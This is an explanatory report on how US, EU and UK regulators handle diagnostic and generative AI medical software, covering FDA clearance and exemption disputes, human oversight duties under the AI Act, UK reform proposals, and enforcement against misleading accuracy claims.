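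FDA clearance doesn't establish that a hospital will need fewer staff. The rule for diagnostic software concerns accuracy, not reading time. Triage software only changes the order in which cases are read. A queueing calculation by FDA researchers shows that the waiting time it saves depends on how busy the department is.

The software may also perform worse at a hospital than it did in the maker's tests. In its letter about stroke triage software, the FDA acknowledged that performance in clinical practice "may not match the premarket data". The special controls require makers to warn of situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality in some groups of patients. The hospital has to find out how often those situations arise among its own patients.

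### Harrison.ai's request for an exemption

On October 22, 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let experienced makers skip the 510(k) for some new products. The petition, which the consultancy Rubrum Advising filed for the company, covered all four types of software in the table.

A maker with a clearance for triage software could have sold new triage products without FDA review. A maker with a clearance for any one of the other three types could have sold new products of all three types without review. For example, a company with cleared software for detecting lung nodules could have launched software that grades breast lesions.

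In return, makers would have had to monitor their products after sale, give users more information and provide training. The special controls would still have applied, so makers would have had to do the same tests, but the FDA would not have checked those tests before sale.

Supporters argued that the current process keeps useful software from US patients. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* summarises their complaint that makers often sell a much more limited version in the United States, and that the US route suits fast-changing AI less well than the European one. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says that commenters, who submitted 48 public comments, broadly agreed that this gap exists and that patients lose out as a result. They disagreed on the remedy, and most opposed the exemption.

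The American College of Radiology (ACR), which represents US radiologists, expected most makers to comply in good faith. But it warned that an exemption could allow "strategically flexible interpretations" of the rules, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The ACR also reported its members' concern that companies with little regulatory experience might misjudge which products qualified. Requiring one earlier clearance would not fully solve that problem, because a company can get one with a consultant's help and still have little experience.

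The FDA refused the exemption on April 1, 2026. By law, the exemption would have taken effect if the agency had not replied within 180 days, or by about April 20.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA mainly argued that one clearance is little guide to a maker's next product. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked at all the 510(k)s it had cleared under one product code for this kind of software over several years. It had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the test methods or results. Many of the makers already had an authorisation for similar software.

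This is good evidence that experience doesn't guarantee an adequate submission, but weaker evidence that the reviews protected patients. A hold means the FDA wanted something more before deciding, and all the makers eventually satisfied it. Some problems may have been serious, such as a test set that left out an important group of patients, while others may have been gaps in paperwork. The FDA also chose the product code, and Carey's account doesn't give the number of submissions.

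The FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnostic software as interchangeable. To test detection software, a maker must check whether it locates lesions anywhere in an image. Some diagnostic software scores a spot chosen by the radiologist, and to test it the maker must check whether the score separates cancers from harmless lesions. A maker skilled at the first kind of test isn't necessarily skilled at the second.

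Another objection was that each maker would have assessed the risk of its own product and decided how much monitoring was enough. The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency argued that it had no legal power to grant the exemption and that granting it would be against the public interest.

The last dispute was over whether radiologists would readily detect a change that made the device less safe before it caused harm, a question the FDA asks about a device's users when it considers an exemption. Harrison.ai claimed that they would, by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, because a patient's true condition is often unknown when the radiologist reads the scan. If the software marks a spot on a mammogram, for example, the radiologist may need a biopsy to learn whether the mark was right.

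A gradual fault would be even harder to see. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, of which 30 show cancer, and an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The software would then fail to mark about six cancers a year instead of three. The radiologist might find some of these unaided but would learn of the others only months or years later, when the women developed symptoms or came back for screening. Even then, the increase from three to six could be due to chance.

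The FDA's position is consistent with its clearing these products on the understanding that a clinician will review their output. A radiologist can correct an error in one patient's scan by reading the image carefully, but noticing that a product has become less accurate requires someone to compare many patients' results with what later happened to those patients.

### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA suggested that makers use predetermined change control plans to achieve some of what Harrison.ai wanted. In such a plan, a maker lists the changes it expects to make to a device and explains how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan when it clears the device, the maker can later make those changes without a new 510(k). The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative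 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Suppose the maker of lung-nodule software expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software on images from that scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity and specificity stay above set minimums on a separate test set. But extending the software to breast cancer would change what it is for, so the maker would have to submit a new 510(k).

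A plan gives makers much less freedom than the exemption would have, because the FDA agrees to both the change and the test in advance. Harrison.ai wanted makers to decide both themselves. A plan suits a company that wants to improve a product regularly, but it doesn't help much with launching a new one.

### UpDoc's conversational insulin app

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app with such a plan. It helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients enter their blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app gives them the dose to take. A language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

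A health care provider sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to the FDA's clearance documents. The provider can follow the patient's data but doesn't have to approve each dose.

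UpDoc compared its app with d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator with the same intended use, and supplied software tests and usability studies with patients and clinicians. It did not have to submit a clinical trial. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable".

This makes sense for the dose calculation, which was not new, but the conversation can introduce errors. If a patient reports a reading of 118 and the app records 180, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number, and the patient could take too much insulin. The usability studies found no use errors that could compromise safety, but the summary gives no figure for how often the app records a spoken number incorrectly.

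UpDoc's change control plan covers six kinds of change. Some are modest, such as adding Spanish and Mandarin or changing the app's layout. Others affect treatment more directly, such as updating the maximum dose a provider can set or adding doses linked to meals. Every software test must pass before a release. The dosing logic must also stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose, so UpDoc could not use the plan to let the language model choose doses.

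It is not clear whether the FDA considers this a generative AI device. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company describes it as the first cleared medical software with a patient-facing language model. But the FDA's decision summary does not mention a language model, and in September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The FDA may be counting only devices in which the model performs the medical function, though it hasn't said so publicly.

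The public record also doesn't identify the model or its version, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). An outsider therefore can't tell whether a hospital is using the model UpDoc tested.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

A product that relied on a language model for the medical decision itself would be much harder to test. A mammography program receives one kind of image and returns marks and scores, while a chatbot can receive almost any sentence and may answer the same question differently each time. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA has acknowledged that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

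That admission comes from a discussion paper the FDA published on August 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. It is not guidance, even in draft. The paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it proposes no change in policy and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four levels of independence:

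- The software gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
- It directs someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely by itself.

A less independent function can still be riskier. Telling a patient to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, but telling a patient how to adjust insulin carries a lot, even though both are only advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. The FDA is also considering whether to treat software for patients as riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an answer is wrong. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this reasoning resembles the independent review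 criterion for decision support software.

As Covington points out, the FDA doesn't explain how the risk levels correspond to the existing device classes, or how much evidence each level would require. UpDoc's clearance suggests that a device's design matters as well as its task. Adjusting insulin is one of the FDA's examples of a high-risk function, but UpDoc needed no clinical study because a conventional algorithm calculates the dose.

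### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA proposes that makers gather evidence before sale through a process loosely based on how doctors qualify. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a range of skills and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. A maker would first benchmark its software on large sets of test cases, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions.

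The benchmarks could cover ten areas, including clinical knowledge, dose calculations, performance across accents and dialects, and whether the software flags uncertainty. Another is how well it recognises an emergency. A tester might simulate a patient whose mild chest discomfort gets worse over several messages, and record when the software advises calling an ambulance. Sending every patient to hospital would also count as a failure. The maker would have to test the finished product, since the same language model can behave differently with different instructions and safeguards.

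Benchmarks have a known weakness, which is that a language model may have seen the questions and answers during training. It could then score well without being able to handle a new case. This is one reason to follow them with clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods, from least to most demanding:

- running the software on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which it works on live cases but nobody uses its output
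- conversations with actors playing patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study. However, the first two methods can't show whether clinicians would catch the software's errors, because no clinician acts on its output. A maker that relies on human review as a safeguard would need a study in which clinicians receive the output and decide what to do. Automation bias is one of the benchmarking topics, but a benchmark can only show whether the software's wording seems likely to encourage it.

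### Less certainty before sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI product before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. The maker might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for a gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics, a firm that companies pay to help them obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything.

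To show with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 1,000 answers, a maker would need about 3,000 test answers without a single such error. Having clinicians grade them all would be expensive, and the maker might have to repeat the test after a major update. But if the maker skips the test, dangerous errors could go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000, and the software gives 10,000 answers a week, of which clinicians review 100. They would take about 10 weeks on average to come across the first dangerous error, and by then the software would have made about 100.

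The trade therefore makes more sense where a wrong answer does little harm or someone can correct it in time. Reviewing more answers would find problems sooner, and the FDA asks whether other software could do some of the monitoring. Software could check every answer cheaply, but a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first.

The agency already allows something similar on a small scale. In a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), companies can collect data from real use without first getting authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

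Outside such pilots, the FDA may be slow to change. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. In Lenz's experience as a regulatory consultant, the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

Monitoring would also have to cover changes that the device maker did not make. Many products depend on a language model from another company, which might update it without warning. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce changes. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed set of tests every night, which could reveal a sudden change within a day, but only if the change affected the kinds of cases in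 the test set.

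## What do European and British rules require of oversight and claims?

In the European Union, two laws apply to AI that diagnoses disease. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 governs what a maker must prove before sale and what it may claim. The AI Act of 2024 adds human oversight duties, including some for hospitals, but these don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government agreed in October 2026 to rebuild its rules for medical AI but has not yet changed the law.

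### Rule 11 and the harm a wrong decision could do

Rule 11 of the MDR sorts software by what could happen if a decision based on it went wrong.

| Software that provides information for | Class |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or treatment decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Such decisions that could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb |
| Other diagnostic or treatment decisions | IIa |
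| Neither diagnosis nor treatment, in most cases | I |

EU guidance gives software that analyses images to guide treatment in acute stroke as an example of a class III device. The classification rule has separate provisions for software that monitors vital signs.

A doctor's ability to review the software's reasoning makes no difference under Rule 11, but in the United States it can keep a text-based tool out of device regulation. In 2017, under the older device law, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, even though a doctor writes the prescription.

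The class also determines who checks the evidence. Makers of class I software generally certify it themselves, while software in any higher class needs a certificate from a notified body. The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs a notified body. A product that moved down to class I would therefore no longer be subject to either the outside check or the AI Act's high-risk duties.

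### Clinical evaluation

Every maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering and assessing clinical data to show that the device is safe, works as intended and does more good than harm. EU guidance divides this into three steps for software. For a mammography program, the maker would show that the features it looks for are associated with cancer, that it detects those features reliably, and that its results are clinically useful for the women and clinics it is meant for.

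Under the MDR, the maker proposes and justifies how much evidence is enough, and the notified body decides whether to agree. The MDR doesn't prescribe a reader study, whereas the US rules effectively require one for detection and diagnostic software. Makers must publish a summary of the evidence only for class III and implantable devices, which helps explain why buyers can find so little about many CE-marked products.

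Efficiency matters little in this process. The MDR defines a clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, on patient management or on public health. A shorter wait for stroke treatment could qualify, but saving a radiologist an hour would not by itself. A notified body may therefore certify a product without examining the time savings its manufacturer advertises.

### Article 7 and misleading claims

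Article 7 of the MDR covers labels, instructions and advertising. It prohibits anything that may mislead a user or patient about a device's intended purpose, safety or performance, in any of four ways:

- claiming functions or properties that the device doesn't have
- giving a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, or about what the device can do
- failing to mention a likely risk of using it as intended
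- suggesting uses outside the intended purpose that the maker had assessed

The last of these is the easiest to apply to diagnostic AI. If a company has certified its software as an aid for radiologists who read every mammogram, it can't advertise that they may skip the low-risk ones.

It is less clear when an omission breaks the rules. DeepHealth's US announcement for its breast ultrasound software reported higher sensitivity but left out the fall in specificity. In a European advertisement, whether that omission was allowed would depend on whether extra false alarms are a "likely risk". There is a good argument that they are, since a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy.

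Claims about time are even harder to assess under the MDR, which defines performance as a device's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If that purpose is to help find cancer, a maker could argue that reading time is not part of performance, so Article 7 does not cover an exaggerated claim about time saved. A regulator could reply that speed is one of the device's properties. A hospital that bought software because of such a claim might have a stronger case under general advertising law or its own contract.

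### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A maker can build safeguards into the product, specify ones for the hospital to put in place, or both.

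The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Possible example in breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected performance | Knowing that the software does worse on one type of scanner, and noticing if it suddenly flags twice as many women |
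| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Studying past cancers that the software scored low |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that Transpara's top score marks the riskiest tenth of examinations, most of which show no cancer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recalling a woman whom the software rated low-risk |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar | Switching the software off and returning to double reading |

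Clause (b) uses the term "automation bias" and refers in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as most diagnostic AI does.

Stopping the software safely under clause (e) depends on staffing and scheduling as well as a stop button. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. If a screening programme reduced its staff to match and then had to stop the software, its radiologists would face nearly 80% more readings. The programme could do this safely only if it had spare capacity or could postpone appointments.

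A fifth paragraph applies only to certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric features. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for a diagnosis.

### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 specifies what a reviewer must be able to do but sets no standard for how well they must do it. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could reject any suggestion, as clause (d) requires, but usually gave the wrong grade when the suggestion was wrong.

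Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. In the 2025 Lahore trial, flawed advice lowered scores even among physicians trained to evaluate a language model's output. A maker could formally meet clause (b) with a warning in the manual and a short training video.

A stricter rule would require makers to test typical users with planted errors and report how many of the errors the users corrected and how many right answers they overturned. Article 15 of the Act requires makers to declare accuracy in the instructions, but this could be the accuracy of the software alone. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that makers can follow to show compliance, and these could specify such a test.

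Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require a person to review each case, which matters for rule-out software such as Vara's. Oversight has to be effective and proportionate to the risk, so it might mean a radiologist checking every image or a team monitoring error rates.

### What the hospital must do

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as hospitals, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a junior doctor who has to justify every override to a manager may not feel free to disagree with the software. The Article doesn't mention time or caseload, though a radiologist with 15 seconds per image can do little to check the software's output.

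The hospital must also monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also tell staff before it introduces a high-risk system at work.

Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short in breast screening, because many interval cancers appear a year or more after the mammogram. By then the hospital might have deleted the record of what the software showed and what the radiologist did.

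Article 26 does less for patients than for staff. It requires organisations to tell people when AI helps make decisions about them, but only for uses on a separate list, which includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnostic imaging.

### One law or two?

These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to August 2, 2028. The AI Act also exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later significantly changes their design. A hospital could therefore keep using an older program for years without Article 14 applying to it.

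Articles 14 and 26 might never bind makers and hospitals directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI by moving the MDR to a different part of the AI Act's annex. The Commission would instead have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing detailed rules under the MDR. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duties could disappear even if the maker's remained. The same proposal would loosen Rule 11 for some lower-risk software.

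The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the change. Unless they do, the 2028 date stands. The Commission has continued to prepare for the Act and, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), has consulted on guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, replied that the guidelines could create legal uncertainty for devices that combine AI with fixed rules. UpDoc, the US insulin app, is one such device, and it is unclear whether the AI Act's duties should cover the whole app or only the language model.

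Industry also argues more broadly that the two laws require much the same work. Both require risk management, technical documentation, a quality system and monitoring after sale. Makers fear having to satisfy two sets of definitions and standards, and notified bodies need staff who can assess both. If this delays an accurate product by a year, patients lose a year of its benefits. To limit the duplication, the AI Act lets makers combine the paperwork and lets the notified body check compliance with both laws in one assessment.

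The best argument for keeping both regimes is that they regulate slightly different things. The MDR requires makers to reduce errors in use, but it doesn't mention automation bias, and most of its duties fall on makers and sellers. It has no general counterpart to the hospital's duty to choose competent overseers and give them authority. Legislators could write these duties into device law and drop the second regime, which would answer most of industry's complaint. Moving the MDR within the annex would not by itself add these duties to device law.

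### The UK Commission's 44 recommendations

Britain's device rules date from 2002 and follow older EU directives, which had no equivalent of Rule 11. Many makers of AI software can therefore put their own products in class I and sell them without an outside check. This leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

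The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to propose better regulation. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported on September 10, 2026. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), its main conclusion is that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system.

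One recommendation is staged authorisation, which the government's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the maker would earn fuller authorisation by showing the model was safe and worked well. HTN reports that participating hospitals would have to show they were ready for AI.

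The supervised stage could show how often the software misses cancers. For example, two radiologists might keep reading 20,000 mammograms while new software scores them in the background. If they find 120 cancers and the software rated 12 of these low-risk, its miss rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 17%. Once radiologists stop reading the low-risk mammograms, nobody can measure the miss rate this directly.

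The Commission also wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. Makers would report worsening performance and new risks. Regulators could withdraw approval from products that no longer worked well, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The public could search for safety information about a particular device, including incident reports. The Commission recommends stronger enforcement powers, including fines, for makers that break the rules.

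### Oversight and evidence in the Commission's report

In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the two doctors who led the work write that patients and the public consistently stressed human oversight. The Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, held workshops with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that an earlier call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that one of the main findings was that AI should augment clinical decisions, not replace them.

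This is good evidence of what people want, but the two demands can conflict. If a program is more accurate alone than with a reviewer, the public can't have both the greatest accuracy and a human decision in every case.

Two recommendations could make oversight more effective. One is for the MHRA to advise makers on human factors, meaning how people use a product, when they design and test software. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in England's health services, welcomes this idea in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Such guidance could recommend that makers test whether clinicians notice wrong output, which Article 14 doesn't require.

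The other is for contracts to state which safeguards the maker will provide and which the hospital will. HTN quotes the Commission's aim that front-line staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract might require the maker to announce every update and the hospital to audit a sample of cases each month, so that the radiologist is not the only safeguard.

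The foreword says that any technology must prove its worth, and asks for evidence of its benefits, safety and downstream consequences. HTN reports that 61% of those who answered the call for evidence considered the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient, and 65% wanted more done to monitor products after sale. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so these figures don't represent clinicians or the public in general. Two-thirds of industry respondents said the current framework restricts innovation, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*.

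The Commission responded partly by proposing less regulation where the risk is low. techUK, which represents technology companies, reports that the Commission wants clarity on when certain low-risk decision support tools are not medical devices. The MHRA already makes a similar distinction for software that listens to consultations. HTN notes that products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are outside the current device rules. Like the US exemption, this exclusion relies on the clinician to notice what the software got wrong or left out.

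### What the government has accepted, and what is not yet law

On October 6, 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities for the first year.

| Theme | Priorities |
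|---|---|
| Regulation over a product's life | 1. Modernise the rules for AI devices<br>2. Fair access and outcomes, especially for underserved groups<br>3. Stronger checks after sale<br>4. Safe updates and earlier access for patients |
| Shared responsibility | 5. Conditions for safe use, including risk controls<br>6. Readiness of the health system, including staff training<br>7. Stronger accountability and a culture of reporting |
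| Trust and predictability | 8. Transparency and public confidence<br>9. Clearer rules that are easier to navigate<br>10. More regulatory expertise and better evidence on AI |

None of this changed the law. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on predetermined change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed timetable by spring 2027. By then, the agency will also consult on which software counts as a device and how to classify it. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says the government will change the definitions through secondary legislation only after that consultation. Until then, manufacturers can classify their own software as class I where the 2002 rules allow it.

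Some of the commitments are also weaker than the word "accepted" suggests. The MHRA has committed only to exploring staged authorisation and additional enforcement powers, so supervised approval and new fines are both uncertain. A health bill would let the government create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself, but Arnold & Porter notes that the bill leaves the details to later regulations.

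The most important proposal for claims may be a new way of judging a product's intended purpose. Burges Salmon reports that regulators would consider what the software does, how its maker designed it and where people use it. At present, a company might label a program as an aid to full reading but design its worklist so that a radiologist can approve 50 "normal" cases with one click. Under the proposal, the MHRA could treat the program as software for skipping those readings and ask for evidence that skipping them is safe.

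### How NICE judges value

Even when a product is permitted for sale, the NHS must still decide whether to buy it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on that decision, and it examines clinical effects separately from costs and staff time.

NICE's evidence standards for digital products, revised in 2022, group products into tiers by purpose. A tool that only saves staff time or money, with no measurable effect on individual patients, belongs in the lowest tier. Software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment belongs in the highest. Its maker has to show clinical benefit compared with current care, show that the claimed benefits appear in real use, and estimate the effect on the NHS budget. A product can therefore meet the requirements for accuracy without showing any savings.

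In September 2023, NICE applied this approach to AI that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. It considered 14 products, including Qure.ai's qXR, and decided that the NHS needed more research before using them for this purpose. It had found no suitable studies in these patients that compared clinicians who had the software with clinicians who did not. NICE asked researchers to measure accuracy, the time to report an X-ray, the time to a CT scan and diagnosis, the number of CT scans, and the cost. The number of scans matters because more false alarms could increase demand for CT and make all patients wait longer.

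The LungIMPACT trial later measured several of these outcomes for qXR's prioritisation feature. It found that reports came sooner but diagnoses did not, so a maker that had measured only reporting time could have presented the result as a success.

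## What happens when a claim is misleading or a product fails in use?

Once a product is on sale, US officials can challenge what its maker says about it under either of two legal theories.

Promotion can change a product's intended use and legally make it a different device. If a company sells software for measuring how far a knee bends and then advertises it as a test for arthritis, the FDA can treat it as an unauthorised diagnostic device. Even if the claim is true, the company has broken the law because the FDA never reviewed that use.

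The other theory is deception, where the truth of the claim matters a great deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and if it could affect their decisions, according to Hall Render's *FTC Proposes Section 5 Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026). States have similar laws. A company can therefore deceive its customers even if its software has FDA clearance or is not a medical device.

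### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims.

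The Texas Attorney General's office alleged that Pieces had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, as WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time and receiving summaries for staff to use. According to the Attorney General's press release, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals about safety.

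Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement. Because the two sides settled, no court ruled on whether the rate was accurate.

Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. Instead it accepted these terms:

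- When it advertises a measure of how good its output is, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated it. It can skip the explanation if an independent auditor's findings support the claim.
- It may not misrepresent its products' accuracy, or how it tests and monitors them.
- It must disclose any financial arrangement with people who endorse its products.
- It must give customers documents that cover the training data, the intended purpose, the known risks and the ways in which misuse could make errors more likely.

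*The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the documents must also help users "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". This may be the most useful term for a hospital, which could check the advertised rate against its own records. WilmerHale describes the ban on misrepresentation as permanent, but according to Singer and colleagues the whole settlement ends automatically after five years.

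### How much evidence the claim needed

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the company needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, *n* is about 300,000. If the reviewers find a severe error, the company needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

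| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years for one full-time reviewer. Pieces had enough summaries to check, since it had generated more than 5.4 million by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare.

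Even a product that meets the claim would often fail this test. If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised maximum, a sample of 300,000 summaries would still contain at least one 78% of the time. If reviewers overlook a third of severe errors, the company would need to check 450,000 summaries and find none.

The explanation that Texas required is useful because the error rate means little without definitions. A reader needs to know what counts as severe and whether the 100,000 refers to summaries or single statements. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries. Across 5.4 million summaries, that would be about 1,080 severe errors, compared with 54 if the rate were one per 100,000 summaries.

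Punctuation can also change what a claim means. In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) gave its hallucination rate as "<.001", with no percent sign. That means fewer than 1 in 1,000 if read as a proportion, but fewer than 1 in 100,000 if read as a percentage. A company could support the first claim with a hundredth of the evidence needed for the second.

### Exercise equipment that diagnosed disease

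The FDA's 2025 warning letters to Exer Labs and SeniorLife Technologies show how the intended use theory works. Both companies sold AI that analyses how people move, and both relied on a category called measuring exercise equipment, which covers products that support exercise rehabilitation and take measurements such as range of motion. Makers can sell these products without a 510(k) as long as they keep to that use.

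Exer Labs went further on its website. The FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) lists phrases including "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK [musculoskeletal] Disorders". The company also offered screening for patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. The FDA replied that screening and diagnosis are "not limited to measurement of exercises", so the exemption did not apply and the company was selling an unauthorised device.

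SeniorLife advertised tests of walking and balance that "provide a quick pre-diagnosis", and a five-minute iPad test that tracks a person's gaze for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025) uses nearly the same reasoning as the agency's letter to Exer Labs. *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, a commentary by the law firm AGG on an August 2025 warning letter, cautions makers that words such as "detect", "predict" and "screen" can quickly change what a product is for.

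The FDA did not say in either letter that the tests gave wrong answers, so the letters should not be read as findings of inaccuracy. SeniorLife had also claimed a 58% reduction in falls, citing a Japanese study, and the agency quoted this claim as evidence of what the product was for without discussing whether it was true.

SeniorLife did face one charge of making false statements. Its app store pages showed the FDA's logo and the words "FDA Approved", and its website said "FDA Certified", but the FDA had neither approved nor certified the product. US device law prohibits false or misleading labelling, so the FDA can sometimes act against deception as well.

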